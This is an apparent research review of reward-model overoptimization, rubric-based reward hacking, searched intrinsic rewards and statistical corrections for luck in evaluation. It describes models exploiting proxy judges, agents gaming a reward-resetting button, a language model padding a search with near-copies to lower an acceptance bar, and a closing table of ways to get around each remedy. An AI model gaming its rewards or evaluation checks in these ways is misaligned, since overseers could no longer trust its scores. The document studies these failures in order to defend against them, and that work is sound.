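A reward model is a network trained on human comparisons to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured what happens when developers optimize a language model hard against one. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they trained smaller "proxy" models on 90,000 of them. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked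 how the gold model scored its answers.

They used two kinds of optimization. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favorite. In reinforcement learning, the language model's own weights change. Either way, the gold score rose at first and then fell, although the proxy score continued to rise. Two simple curves fit the gold score:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = d\,(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = d\,(\alpha - \beta \ln d)$$

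The distance d is the square root of the KL divergence, which measures how far the distribution of outputs has moved from the starting model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy and differ between the two methods (β no longer denotes the penalty). The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β), and the whole gain is gone by twice that distance. The curve was fitted on n up to 1,000 and predicted well when tested up to n = 60,000. Later exploitation can therefore be forecast, but only with gold scores from an earlier stage of optimization against the same proxy.

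Independent, normally distributed noise can't explain why the gold score falls, because under such noise it would keep rising with the proxy score. Heavy-tailed errors could explain it, but Gao and colleagues mainly attribute the fall to outputs outside the proxy's training range. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to score them higher and keeps doing so after extra length stops helping.

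Would an ordinary validation score have shown which proxies were fragile? Gao and colleagues suspected that proxies with equal validation loss would hold up equally well, and found weak evidence for this. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, examined the question more directly. They trained ten reward models on the same comparisons but flipped a different share of the labels for each. Each model then took a turn as the truth while the other nine served as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. For each pair, they calculated how much of the achievable improvement the proxy delivered:

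$$\frac{\text{true score after training on the proxy} - \text{starting score}}{\text{true score after training on the truth} - \text{starting score}}$$

The proxy's accuracy on test comparisons had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the results of best-of-n sampling and 0.61 with those of reinforcement learning. Accuracy on fresh data therefore helps predict the results of optimisation, but proxies with similar accuracy led to quite different results. The 90 pairs are weaker evidence than 90 independent pairs would be, because they come from only ten models. Random label flips are also a mild kind of error, because they create no consistent flaw for training to exploit.

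Average accuracy can also hide where the errors are. For reinforcement learning, Wen and colleagues found that accuracy was more informative when the test compared top-ranked answers with mid-ranked ones. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion from theory and traces overoptimization mainly to errors among the highest-scoring outputs. A validation set of typical answers contains few such outputs.

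In *Better Call Reward* (2026), training a legal-reasoning model against a proxy lowered its accuracy on 320 held-out questions by 43 percentage points, while its answers grew longer and contained more citations and legal jargon. On a smaller set of 84 questions, accuracy had already dropped from 50% to 33% between steps 15 and 45 of 476. The KL divergence from the starting model was still below 0.01 at that point, so a small divergence does not rule out a large loss of accuracy.

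### Metoyer's searched rewards

Those proxies were networks fitted to labels. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) instead studied rewards that a program found by searching, and observed both inflation and exploitation in the same reward.

The agents in this study learn to move through small grid worlds, where they pick up keys and open doors. They receive a task reward plus an extra reward meant to help them learn. The extra reward responds to four events: seeing a new view, picking something up, dropping it, and opening or closing a door or box. Each event has a "need" h between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.5. The event lowers the need, and the need may refill over time. The agent's extra reward at each step is the drop in

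$$V = \sum_{k=1}^{4} w_k h_k^2$$

A candidate reward is a choice of weight, relief and refill rate for each event, or twelve numbers in all.

Metoyer searched this twelve-dimensional space in two ways. The first, CMA-ES (covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy), draws a group of candidates from a normal distribution and scores them. It then shifts the distribution towards the best candidates and stretches it in the directions where they lay, so the next group is more likely to score well. It ran for 12 generations of ten candidates. The second, random search, drew 120 candidates without using scores to guide the search.

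The program scored each candidate by training agents with it on two tasks, using three random seeds per task, and averaging their success rates over the course of training. The three highest-scoring candidates from each search were then tested with ten new seeds per task.

| Search method | Candidate | Search score | Score on fresh seeds | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMA-ES | 92 | 0.707 | 0.587 | −0.120 |
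| CMA-ES | 113 | 0.692 | 0.596 | −0.096 |
| CMA-ES | 94 | 0.676 | 0.497 | −0.179 |
| Random | 57 | 0.610 | 0.632 | +0.022 |
| Random | 116 | 0.584 | 0.626 | +0.042 |
| Random | 103 | 0.510 | 0.619 | +0.108 |

The scores of all three CMA-ES finalists fell on fresh seeds, as the winner's curse would predict. But the scores of all three random-search finalists rose, which it doesn't predict, since they too were selected as the best of 120 noisy scores. Metoyer notes that the fresh seeds may have been easier or harder for some candidates and that differences between processors added more noise, but the study tested neither explanation. The study also hadn't registered the winner's-curse interpretation as a hypothesis beforehand.

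A later stage of the same study adds a little evidence. Metoyer kept candidate 113 from CMA-ES and candidate 57 from random search and ran both on 20 more seeds per task. Averaged over the two tasks, candidate 113 scored 0.593, almost the same as before, and candidate 57 scored 0.581. Candidate 113's earlier drop was therefore repeatable, but candidate 57's earlier rise disappeared. By these figures, the search had overstated candidate 113 by about 0.10 and candidate 57 by about 0.03.

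Despite the inflation, candidate 113 was useful. On a task that the search had never used, it scored 0.457, against 0.298 for candidate 57 and 0.004 for agents with only the task reward. (An older reward designed by hand, with events specific to that task, scored 0.768.)

Metoyer then gave the agents a button that set all four needs to zero without penalty. On one of the tasks used in the search, agents trained with candidate 113 scored 0.829 without the button and 0.136 with it. Agents trained on the task reward alone had scored 0.286, although on different seeds. The formula for V explains the drop. Pressing the button at the start earns all 0.64 of the extra reward that candidate 113 can give in an episode. The needs for picking up, dropping and opening never refill under this candidate, so after one press those events earn no extra reward, and the agent is no longer guided towards the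 key and the door. Late in training the agents pressed the button on only 7.9% of steps, less often than an agent choosing among the seven actions at random.

This selection process was stricter than the one AutoMetrics uses, because the search evaluated each reward by what agents trained on it achieved. Exploits available in the two training tasks would have counted against a candidate reward. Neither task contained the button, and Metoyer concludes that a selection environment "can only select against failures it contains."

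We don't know whether score inflation predicts the collapse, because Metoyer tested the button only with candidate 113. Metoyer did predict that collapse before running the test, but from the reward's formula. Pressing the button at the start gives a reward equal to a quarter of the sum of the four weights, and that sum was positive. The same calculation for candidate 57 gives 0.175, also positive, so the rule would predict a collapse there too, even though candidate 57's score was hardly inflated.

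### Training against rubrics

The 2026 studies of rubrics are closer to ordinary AI evaluation. They use reinforcement learning to raise a language model's rubric scores on open-ended questions.

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained the same 7-billion-parameter model with a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and with a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three leading models from different companies graded the results but took no part in training. At regular intervals, the researchers calculated the share, by weight, of the training judge's newly credited criteria that all three panel members rejected.

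| Training judge | Agreement with panel before training (medical, science) | New credits rejected, medical | New credits rejected, science |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 83%, 76% | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 92%, 92% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

With the weak judge, the training score rose steeply while the panel's score soon leveled off. On a separate medical benchmark, the model trained with the weak judge peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. The check before training identified the riskier judge, but the scale of the problem would have been hard to guess from it, because GPT-4o-mini had wrongly credited only about 10% of all criteria on the starting model's medical answers.

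The weak judge made about seven times as many mistakes as the other judge, but both made the same kinds in nearly the same proportions. For example, both accepted half of a two-part requirement, or a related idea in place of the right one. These proportions barely changed during training, so a sample of early errors would have shown which kinds to expect.

Even with a perfect judge, the rubric would be imperfect. To isolate this problem, Mahmoud and colleagues asked the panel to compare the model's answers from before and after it was trained with the strong judge. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the medical rubrics, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it didn't. Completeness had improved by 1.1 points on a seven-point scale, but factual correctness had dropped by 0.9, relevance by 1.1 and conciseness by 2.9. The rubrics placed 90% of their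 weight on things an answer should contain and only 9% on errors or things to avoid, so adding material nearly always raised the score.

The drop in overall quality gives a rough estimate of how much each problem contributed. With the weak judge, quality fell by 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science. With the strong judge, it fell by 0.95 and 0.31. These differences suggest that judge error caused at least 58% of the medical decline and 81% of the science decline, and that the rubrics' omissions caused at most the rest, because the strong judge still made some errors. These figures come from one training run per setting. The panel also consists of language models, so it may miss some of the same problems as the training judges.

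### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) found the same divergence on benchmarks the model had not trained on. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as judge, and had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade it every 20 steps. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31% around step 240 and then declined, while the training judge's score on the same answers kept rising to 72%. The gap grew from 29 points to as much as 44. The questions and rubrics were new, so a developer who tested on fresh data with the training judge would have seen steady progress.

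Their remedy is to leave out a random 30% to 50% of the criteria at each training step. All answers to a question are scored on the same remaining criteria, so the comparison between them stays fair. The table shows averages for the 8-billion-parameter model over steps 400 to 600, after the peak.

| | No dropout | About 30% | About 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, stronger judge's score | 28.2 | 29.2 | 30.1 |
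| Medical, gap between judges | 40.3 | 38.7 | 38.4 |
| Science, stronger judge's score | 50.4 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| Science, gap between judges | 37.2 | 29.9 | 29.5 |

Dropout slows the decline but does not stop it. On science questions, the stronger judge's score fell 16 points from its peak with 50% dropout and 22 points without it. The peaks were about equally high. Across three model sizes and both subjects, dropout raised the late scores by 0 to 7 points.

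Why random omission helps is less certain. Write f for the share of criteria dropped, w for a criterion's weight and δ for how far an answer's result on it differs from the group's average. The expected advantage of an answer only shrinks by the factor 1 − f, which the training method cancels out, but the advantage becomes noisy, with variance

$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

Suppose two answers each score 4 points above their group's average, one on a single criterion and the other on four criteria worth 1 point each. If half the criteria are dropped at random, both have an expected advantage of 2 points, but the standard deviation is 2 points for the first and 1 for the second. Training would therefore learn a broad improvement more reliably than a trick that satisfies one criterion. Yang and colleagues call this an intuition, not an established mechanism.

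Other results fit it, though. If three criteria repeat one requirement, dropping each criterion independently with 50% probability removes the requirement in only one step in eight. Dropping similar criteria together removes it half the time, and this worked better than independent dropout in both subjects at every model size. On the medical benchmark, giving extra weight to the criteria that best separated the answers did worse than changing nothing, and so did dropping 60% of the criteria.

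Another approach is to change the rubric as the model changes. *CARE* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) uses a judge to compare the highest-scoring answer at each step with a reference answer from GPT-4.1. If the new answer exploits a criterion, the judge rewrites that criterion or adds a rule that cancels the reward for the exploit. Of the methods compared, only this one kept improving its win rate against the reference answers for all 300 steps. It tries to keep the rubric valid throughout training, whereas a single test on fresh data checks validity only once.

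### AutoMetrics as a training reward

The most encouraging result for learned metrics comes from Ryan and colleagues, who used AutoMetrics to improve an airline-service agent. They split 50 tasks with verifiable outcomes equally between training and testing. The agent attempted each training task eight times, and they used the true results as the ratings. AutoMetrics recommended five metrics, then discarded two because their weights were negative. GEPA, the prompt optimizer, used the remaining three to improve the agent's instructions.

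After 2,000 attempts with the learned metrics as its reward, the agent completed 72% of the test tasks, averaged over five trials. The same optimizer reached 68% with the true outcomes as its reward, and the original agent reached 60%. The test was sound because it measured actual success on unseen tasks, so an answer that only scored well on the metrics got no credit. But there were only 25 test tasks, so the learned metrics' lead over the true reward was a difference of one task. The result shows that the metrics were useful, but not that they were as good as the true reward.

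The optimization was also mild, since GEPA rewrote instructions and left the model's weights unchanged. By contrast, Mahmoud and colleagues' medical runs updated the weights throughout five passes over more than 12,000 prompts, with a group of answers to each. In Yang and colleagues' medical run, the two judges' scores rose together for about 240 steps before they separated, so a short test there would have looked just as good. The airline experiment may have stopped before a similar separation.

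The ratings were also unusually clean, because AutoMetrics learned from true success rather than the human opinions its users normally supply, which may contain shared biases. Ryan and colleagues still saw a risk of learning quirks of the data, because all 200 rated attempts came from 25 tasks.

### Forecasting exploitation before training

Luo and colleagues' work with robots comes closest to testing whether a measure's accuracy before optimisation predicts how well it holds up afterwards. A reward model called Robometer uses video frames to estimate whether a robot has followed an instruction, such as opening the middle drawer. On the untrained robot's attempts, a randomly chosen success scored higher than a randomly chosen failure 85% of the time. Training against Robometer raised the success rate by 10.2 percentage points, but it also added 10.9 points to the rate at which the robot opened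 the wrong drawer and failed the task. Training on true task completion raised the success rate by 13.9 points, with no clear change in wrong-drawer failures.

Most early failures achieved little and scored low, which made the accuracy figure look good. Attempts that opened the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored 0.61 on average, nearly as high as the 0.64 for successes and far above the 0.32 for all attempts. By the formula at the start of this section, mild optimisation makes any type of outcome more common if its average reward is above the overall average. Training therefore replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer openings.

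This suggests that researchers can check a proposed reward before training by labelling the starting system's attempts by type of failure, scoring them with the reward, and seeing whether any type scores higher than the attempts it could replace. Luo and colleagues ran this check in nine studies, and its prediction held in all nine, including seven where they made it before training. In a task where a robot had to stack one of two cubes, the check flagged one of three arrangements. Training raised wrong-cube stacks from 20% to 69% in that arrangement and eliminated them in the other two.

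In a larger set of drawer experiments with a more restricted form of training, the gap between a failure type's average score and the overall average, calculated from the starting system's own outputs, correlated at 0.80 with the later change in that failure. The usual accuracy figure, which measures how well the reward separated successes from wrong-drawer attempts, correlated at only 0.10.

The check only works if someone knows which failure to label, as Metoyer knew about the button. Deliberately attacking the measure can reveal unknown failures. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has one model write bad answers that satisfy every criterion and another repair the rubric so that it catches them. The repaired rubrics identified the better of two answers 77% of the time, against 70% for rubrics written in one pass. They also gave the best results after training in 13 of 15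 settings.

None of these studies shows that inflation on fresh data predicts exploitation. Wen and colleagues related the outcome of training to a proxy's accuracy on fresh data, which differs from inflation because a metric whose score drops a lot between selection and fresh data can still be more accurate than one whose score doesn't drop. Metoyer measured both inflation and exploitation, but measured exploitation for only one reward. Some connection is plausible, because a wide search on few ratings tends to produce lucky metrics and may also find more flawed ones. But inflation measures luck on outputs like those already rated, and exploitation depends on flaws that may appear only in outputs that don't exist yet.

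### An experiment that would test the link

A direct test would need many metrics found by search, and known true scores. A large reward model could supply the true scores, as in Gao and colleagues' work. Simulated raters would add random noise to these scores and, in half of the searches, a shared bias such as a preference for long answers. The experimenters would also vary the number of ratings (80 or 800) and the number of candidate metrics (30 or 1,000). Running 12 searches in each of the eight combinations would produce 96 winning metrics, and about 85 are enough to detect a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability.

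For each winning metric, the experimenters would record its inflation, its agreement with several thousand fresh ratings and the result of a check like Luo and colleagues'. They would then register their predictions before training copies of one starting model against each metric, with the same number of steps and a few repeated runs. They would track the true score throughout, and the main outcome would be how far it falls from its peak by the end. Runs trained on the true score itself would show how much of any fall is unrelated to the metric.

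The important comparison is among the 12 metrics in each combination, which share the same search settings. A correlation across all 96 metrics could arise because small rating sets cause both inflation and exploitation. If the more inflated metrics within a combination also lead to larger falls, even after allowing for their agreement with fresh ratings, then inflation is an early warning of reward hacking. If the link appears only between combinations, the numbers of ratings and candidates already predict the falls, and measuring each winner's inflation doesn't improve the prediction.

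## Whether finance's statistical corrections work for learned evaluation

Without such an experiment, an evaluator can still use the corrections that finance researchers developed for strategies that perform well by chance. Researchers normally apply these corrections after a search ends. In *Can a search hold its own bar?*, Gençay applied one during the search, so the standard for accepting a strategy depended on how many the program had already tried. A program that writes metrics could do the same, but this creates a new risk because the search can then influence the test it has to pass.

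### A bar that moves with the search

In Gençay's system, a language model proposes a trading strategy, a program backtests it, and the model sees the result before proposing the next one. After every backtest, the program recalculates the luck benchmark from the deflated Sharpe ratio, $B = \sqrt{V}\,K(N)$, which Gençay calls the bar. N is now the number of trials so far, and V is the variance of their Sharpe ratios. The program accepts a candidate only if it beats the best one so far and has a Sharpe ratio above the bar. At the end, it checks the accepted candidate against the final bar and reports "no certifiable discovery" if the candidate fails. This check is milder than the full deflated test, which requires a Sharpe ratio well above the bar.

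Gençay fixed the design in advance and ran 53 searches of up to 100 candidates each. All 16 searches without the bar reported a strategy, while 36 of the 37 with it reported no discovery. The table covers the four settings in which Gençay ran searches both with and without the bar, and its Sharpe ratios are medians on later data. When a search with the bar reported no discovery, Gençay scored the strategy it would have reported without the bar.

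| Data and model | Searches of each kind | Sharpe ratio without the bar | Sharpe ratio with the bar | Discoveries reported with the bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US stocks, GPT-4.1 | 5 | −0.22 | −0.04 | 1 |
| US stocks, Claude Sonnet 5 | 5 | 0.38 | 0.01 | 0 |
| 39 funds, GPT-4.1 | 3 | −0.13 | 0.05 | 0 |
| Company accounts, GPT-4.1 | 3 | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0 |

The bar changed what the searches reported but didn't lead them to better strategies. In all 53 searches, the 95% confidence interval for the chosen strategy's later Sharpe ratio included zero, so none of the 36 refusals was clearly a mistake. The one accepted strategy had a later Sharpe ratio of 0.58 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to 1.54).

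This is weaker evidence for the bar than it looks, because a program that rejected everything would have given the same answer in 36 of the 37 searches. Gençay takes the single acceptance as a sign that the bar discriminates, but later data didn't confirm that strategy either. The intervals typically extended about 0.9 on each side, so a strategy with a true ratio of 0.77 would usually have looked unproven. The study also included no strategy known to be good, so it can't show how many good strategies the bar would reject.

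The bar also served as a stopping rule. In three searches, the program stopped once the bar had been at or above the best score for three trials in a row. This happened after 8 or 9 trials, which cost about $0.10 instead of $1.80, and the later results were in the same broad range as those of full searches. Stopping that early makes sense if there is nothing to find, but in Deng and colleagues' benchmark, where there was, trying more versions of a factor kept improving the results on held-out data.

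### How a mediocre candidate lowers the bar

Gençay shows that an extra trial with a mediocre score lowers the bar, even though more trials mean more chances for a lucky score. Suppose a search has recorded N trials and the next candidate's score equals their average. The sum of squared deviations from the average doesn't change, but the variance V is now that sum divided by N instead of N − 1. The spread √V is therefore multiplied by √((N − 1)/N), a relative fall of about 1/(2N).

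The luck factor K(N) grows roughly as √(2 ln N), so one more trial raises it by a relative 1/(2N ln N). Adding the two changes gives

$$\Delta \log B \approx -\frac{1}{2N}\left(1-\frac{1}{\ln N}\right)$$

This is negative whenever N is 3 or more. At N = 100, the spread falls by 0.50% and the luck factor rises by 0.11%, so the bar falls by about 0.39%. (With the exact K(N) instead of the approximation, it falls by 0.36%.)

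A candidate can lower the bar even if its score isn't exactly average. A score z standard deviations from the average changes the spread by a fraction of about (z² − 1)/(2N), so the bar falls if z² is below 1 − 1/ln N. At N = 100, that covers every score within about 0.88 standard deviations of the average, or roughly 62% of candidates if the scores are normally distributed. In an ordinary search, the less common extreme scores widen the spread enough to offset these reductions, and the bar slowly rises. A search that pads its record with near-copies of a mediocre strategy adds no extreme scores, so the bar falls. Gençay calls this variance dilution. By the formula, adding 30 average trials to a record of 30 would lower the bar by about 21%.

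Gençay proposes two defences. One is a floor under V, set at 0.12 from the records of eight earlier searches, which keeps the bar after 100 trials from dropping below about 0.88. The other is a monotone bar, which never falls. The monotone bar is stricter but leaves a mild incentive to pad the search with routine trials, because once a search holds an accepted candidate, an unusual trial could raise the bar permanently while a routine one would not. The program also rejects exact duplicates before testing them, but near-copies count as real trials.

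To test the defences, Gençay replayed 12 recorded sequences of trials and inserted 30 mediocre near-copies into each, starting at trial 30.

| | Ordinary bar | Bar with a floor | Monotone bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median change in the bar during the padding | −0.18 | −0.05 | no fall |
| Sequences in which a candidate passed after the padding | 4 of 12 | 1 of 12 | 1 of 12 |

Early stopping also worked as a defence, since it ended every one of these sequences before the padding began.

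### Whether the models exploited the weakness

The scripted test shows that padding works, but not that a language model would pad on its own. To find out, Gençay showed GPT-4.1 the bar during some searches and counted near-copies, meaning candidates whose returns correlated at 0.95 or more with those of an earlier trial.

| What the model saw | Type of bar | Median share of near-copies |
|---|---|---|
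| Its raw scores | ordinary | 0.65 |
| Its raw scores and the bar | ordinary | 0.69 |
| Its raw scores and the bar | monotone | 0.64 |
| Only whether it had clearly improved, as in the Ladder | ordinary | 0.64 |

The differences are in the predicted direction. The model made more near-copies when the bar was visible and could fall, and no more than usual when the bar couldn't fall. But the increase is about four near-copies per hundred candidates, with three searches in each row, and it depends on the correlation cutoff. It disappears at a cutoff of 0.90 and is one per hundred at 0.99.

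The only accepted strategy came from a search in which the model was shown its raw scores but not the bar. Variance dilution is therefore a proven weakness of the formula that a script can exploit, but there is little evidence that the models exploited it. Stronger models may be more likely to find it. Claude Sonnet 5 made fewer near-copies than GPT-4.1 under the monotone bar (0.44 against 0.64), but Gençay didn't test whether Claude would make more when shown a bar that could fall.

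### How many independent trials a search contains

Near-copies also make it hard to say what N should be. Gençay measured the overlap among candidates in two ways. The effective rank, which estimates how many separate patterns of returns the candidates contain, is the source of the earlier figure of 6 to 8 per hundred trials. The Kish size is

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)\bar\rho}$$

where ρ̄ is the average correlation between pairs of candidates. For 100 trials with an average correlation of 0.04, it is about 20. In Gençay's searches it was between 10 and 32. The two measures differ by a factor of up to five, so "the effective number of trials" is at best a rough figure.

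Using an effective number instead of the full count would have lowered the bar by 0.19 to 0.36, a large change when most candidates have Sharpe ratios below 1. The bar would be less strict where candidates overlap, but padding would also become more effective, because near-copies raise the average correlation and so lower the effective number. Both parts of the formula would then fall together. Gençay therefore uses the full count during the search and reports the effective number only afterwards, when it can no longer influence the search.

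The more similarly two metrics score outputs, the more likely they are to benefit from the same luck. An evaluator searching for metrics can measure that similarity on thousands of outputs that no person has rated, which is an advantage over a trader, who has only one price history.

### A bar for metrics

The evaluator can also avoid variance dilution by calculating the noise in a worthless metric's Kendall's tau from the number of ratings, instead of estimating it from the observed spread of scores, which near-copies can change. With 80 ratings, the standard error is 0.076. Multiplying that by K(30), which is about 2.07, gives a threshold of about 0.16 for a search over 30 metrics.

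A metric with a true tau of 0.3, close to what AutoMetrics achieved on several tasks, would pass this threshold about 97% of the time, and one with a true tau of 0.1 would pass about 22% of the time. A trading strategy with a true Sharpe ratio of 0.6 would pass the threshold for 100 independent trials over five years only about 12% of the time. Because a good metric is easier to distinguish from luck than a good trading strategy, the correction could be more useful in AI evaluation than in finance.

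Like other corrections for luck, the bar does not correct biases that the raters share. It is also better suited to deciding whether to trust a result than to guiding the search. None of the stricter acceptance rules that Hu and Tang tested led to better instructions than accepting every measured improvement.

### SIREN

Developers often need an accurate estimate of how well a tuned system will perform, rather than a pass or a fail. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method for this, SIREN, which corrects the reported score after a program has searched for better prompts.

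A simulation of two equally good systems illustrates the problem. Each team tries several versions of its system on the same 500 test items and reports the highest score. When both teams try three versions, the first team comes out ahead 48% of the time. When the first team tries 50 versions and the second still tries three, the first team comes out ahead 94% of the time.

SIREN starts when the search has finished. The developer freezes a shortlist of candidates and sets aside test items that the search never used. The program splits these items at random into two halves, scores every candidate on one half, and turns the scores s into weights:

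$$q_k = \frac{e^{s_k/\tau}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_j/\tau}}$$

Here τ (not Kendall's tau) controls how strongly the weights favor the best candidate. The program then applies these weights to the candidates' scores on the other half, so within a split no item is used for both the weights and the final score. It repeats this with ten splits and averages the results. For the confidence interval, it calculates how much each item affected the answer through both the weights and the final scores, and randomly reweights the items about 2,000 times.

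A 95% interval should contain the true value 95% of the time. Zhang and colleagues checked this in simulations.

| Method | Situation | Share of intervals containing the true value |
|---|---|---|
| SIREN | 100 to 2,000 items, 2 to 10 candidates | 93.9–95.9% |
| SIREN | two candidates, from identical to far apart | 93.7–96.0% |
| Same splits, but taking only the best candidate in each | two candidates of similar quality | as low as 89.8% |
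| Best candidate's score with an ordinary interval | 50 equally good candidates, 500 items | 49.3% |

In the last row, every interval that missed was too high. The ordinary interval was wide enough but centered on an inflated score. The problem in the third row is different. When two candidates are close, the best one changes from split to split, and the usual calculation leaves out the noise this adds. SIREN can account for that noise because its weights change smoothly.

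SIREN's intervals are accurate for the quantity it estimates, which is the expected performance of a candidate picked at random according to the weights, not the performance of the winner. In the experiments with real models, τ was 1 and scores ran from 0 to 1, which makes the weights almost equal. If one of ten candidates scores 0.40 and the others 0.30, the best gets a weight of only 11%. The estimate is then close to the average of the shortlist, whereas most developers would deploy the best candidate.

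Across 176 combinations of subject, model, search method and budget, the best candidate's score was 1.85 percentage points above the reference value for SIREN's rule. Much of that gap could exist because the best candidate really is better than the average one. When Zhang and colleagues compared each method with its own target, the average error was 0.22 points for the best candidate's score and 0.24 for SIREN. Both methods relied on items the search had not used, which had probably already removed most of the inflation.

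SIREN is also hard to use with few ratings. In the simulations with ten candidates and 100 items, its intervals averaged 13 points wide. A developer needs those 100 items in addition to the ones used in the search, and AutoMetrics usually has fewer than 100 ratings in all.

### Knockoffs for internal features

A search through an autoencoder's features usually produces a list of discoveries rather than a single best feature, so the natural aim is to limit the false discovery rate, as in factor mining. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) does this with a statistical method called model-X knockoffs.

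For every real feature, the program generates a fake one, the knockoff. The fakes have the same averages as the real features and the same correlations with the others, but the program makes them without looking at the labels. It then fits a single model that predicts the labels from real and fake features together. The statistic for feature j is the size of its weight minus the size of its fake's weight:

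$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

If a feature adds nothing to the prediction, it and its fake are interchangeable, so W is as likely to be −0.2 as +0.2. The number of features with a W of −t or lower therefore estimates how many worthless features have a W of t or higher. To keep the false discovery rate at q, the program accepts every feature above the smallest t that satisfies

$$\frac{1+\text{number of features with } W\le -t}{\text{number of features with } W\ge t}\;\le\; q$$

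Enkhbayar applied this to 32,768 autoencoder features from a small language model, Pythia-70M. The task was to tell positive from negative sentences in film reviews. Enkhbayar kept the 512 most active features, chosen without using the labels, and tested them on 4,096 sentences with a target rate of 10%. The method accepted 129 features at a threshold of 0.158. The formula implies that at most 11 fakes beat their real features by that margin. The correction matters at this scale because an ordinary test at the 5% level would accept about 26 of the 512 features even if all of them were worthless, and about 1,600 of the full 32,768.

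Some of Enkhbayar's conclusions are too strong. The paper states that at most 10% of the 129 discoveries are false, but that limit applies to the average over many uses of the method, not to any one list. It also treats the other 75% of the tested features as noise, although a feature with a weak signal can also fail the test. The guarantee depends on fake features that closely match the real ones. Enkhbayar drew the fakes from a normal distribution, but autoencoder features are exactly zero most of the time, so the match may be poor. The study gives the model's accuracy only on the sentences used to fit it (77.4%), so it doesn't show how well the chosen features work on new sentences.

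The method also doesn't suit small rating sets or short lists of features. Enkhbayar's version needs more examples than features, so with 80 ratings it could test fewer than 80 features. Even if no feature has a large negative W, the fraction is 1 divided by the number accepted, so with a 10% target the method accepts either at least ten features or none. A tool like AutoMetrics, which keeps no more than five metrics, could not guarantee a rate below 20%.

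### What a feature's score leaves open

Even if the statistics are right and an accepted feature predicts the ratings, a developer still doesn't know what will happen if someone changes the feature. *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?* (Guo, Li and Chen, 2026) proves that scores based on natural text generally can't determine this. Natural prompts move a model's activations only in certain directions, and two models can respond identically to changes in those directions but differently to an edit in another direction. Any score calculated from the natural prompts, including a correlation or a significance test, would be the same for both models.

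In one example, a language model completes "In Turkey, people commonly speak" with "Turkish" 35% of the time. Removing the feature that a discovery method had ranked first barely changed this figure, but removing the feature ranked 23rd raised it to 40%.

Guo and colleagues also compared two ways of predicting the effect of removing a feature in four pairs of models and autoencoders. Predictions from the model's gradient, which measures how its output responds to a small change in the activations, had the right sign in 91% to 97% of cases. Predictions from a simple model fitted to the feature's activations had the right sign in 17% to 35%. The fitted model often predicted no effect because it used only the end of the prompt, and Guo and colleagues counted those cases as wrong, so the low figures don't mean that it reliably predicted the opposite sign. They note that error control such as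 Enkhbayar's doesn't test the effects of interventions.

*Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports a similar gap. A feature passed the first test if some next word was more than four times as common as usual when the feature was active. All 16 deliberately meaningless features failed. The researchers then removed each of 405 passing features from the model. For 45% of them, removal hurt the prediction of the associated word clearly more than other predictions. The figure for comparable features linked to other words was 0.5%, so the first test did carry information. The removal test misses some effects, and 70% of the features passed either that test or one that switched the feature on.

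Prediction may be enough when an evaluator uses a feature only to assess finished outputs, but it isn't enough once a developer uses the feature to change a model by editing activations or by training.

### Fresh data, trial records and flaws

A developer who tests a metric once on fresh ratings doesn't need these formulas. The test exposes a metric that scored well by luck, even if nobody counted the trials or knows how much they overlapped. But it uses up ratings. If a developer with 80 ratings holds back 40, the standard error of tau on those 40 is 0.11. A metric that scores 0.3 on them would have a 95% interval from about 0.08 to 0.52, which shows that the metric isn't worthless but is too wide to show much about how good it is.

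Keeping a complete record of trials takes almost no effort. The record doesn't reduce the role of luck by itself, but without it nobody can calculate how high a score must be before luck is an unlikely explanation. Gençay's records are detailed enough for a separate program to recompute every decision exactly, which would reveal an altered record.

None of this corrects a faulty measure. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* gives an extreme example from physics. Researchers who simplify a complicated system often require that the simplified version predict its own future. An empty version, which replaces every state with zero, does this perfectly because its future is always zero. It passed on 124 of 129 chaotic systems, tested on data not used to fit it, and more data would not have exposed the problem. Adding a second requirement, that the simplified version preserve certain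 measurable properties of the original, ruled out the empty version on all 129 systems. In a separate set of constructed examples, the two requirements together accepted all 24 genuine simplifications and none of the 72 empty ones.

The same thing could happen with LLM judges. If a developer selected judges for giving the same grade on repeated runs, a judge that gave every answer a 7 would get a perfect score. Checking whether its grades differ between good and bad answers would reveal the problem, but repeating the consistency test on new answers wouldn't, because the judge would give those a 7 too.

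| Remedy | Does it deal with luck? | Does it find measurement flaws? | How someone could get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A bar inside the search | yes, but may reject good candidates | no | pad the record with mediocre near-copies |
| SIREN | yes, for a weighted mix of candidates | no | tune again and report on the same items |
| Knockoffs | yes, for a list of features | no | redraw the random fakes until a favored feature passes |
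| Fresh ratings, used once | yes | only if the raters or the measure also change | look more than once |
| Complete record of trials | only by making a correction possible | no | leave trials out |
| Deliberately empty candidates | no | yes, if someone thought of the right ones | build candidates that fail only in other ways |
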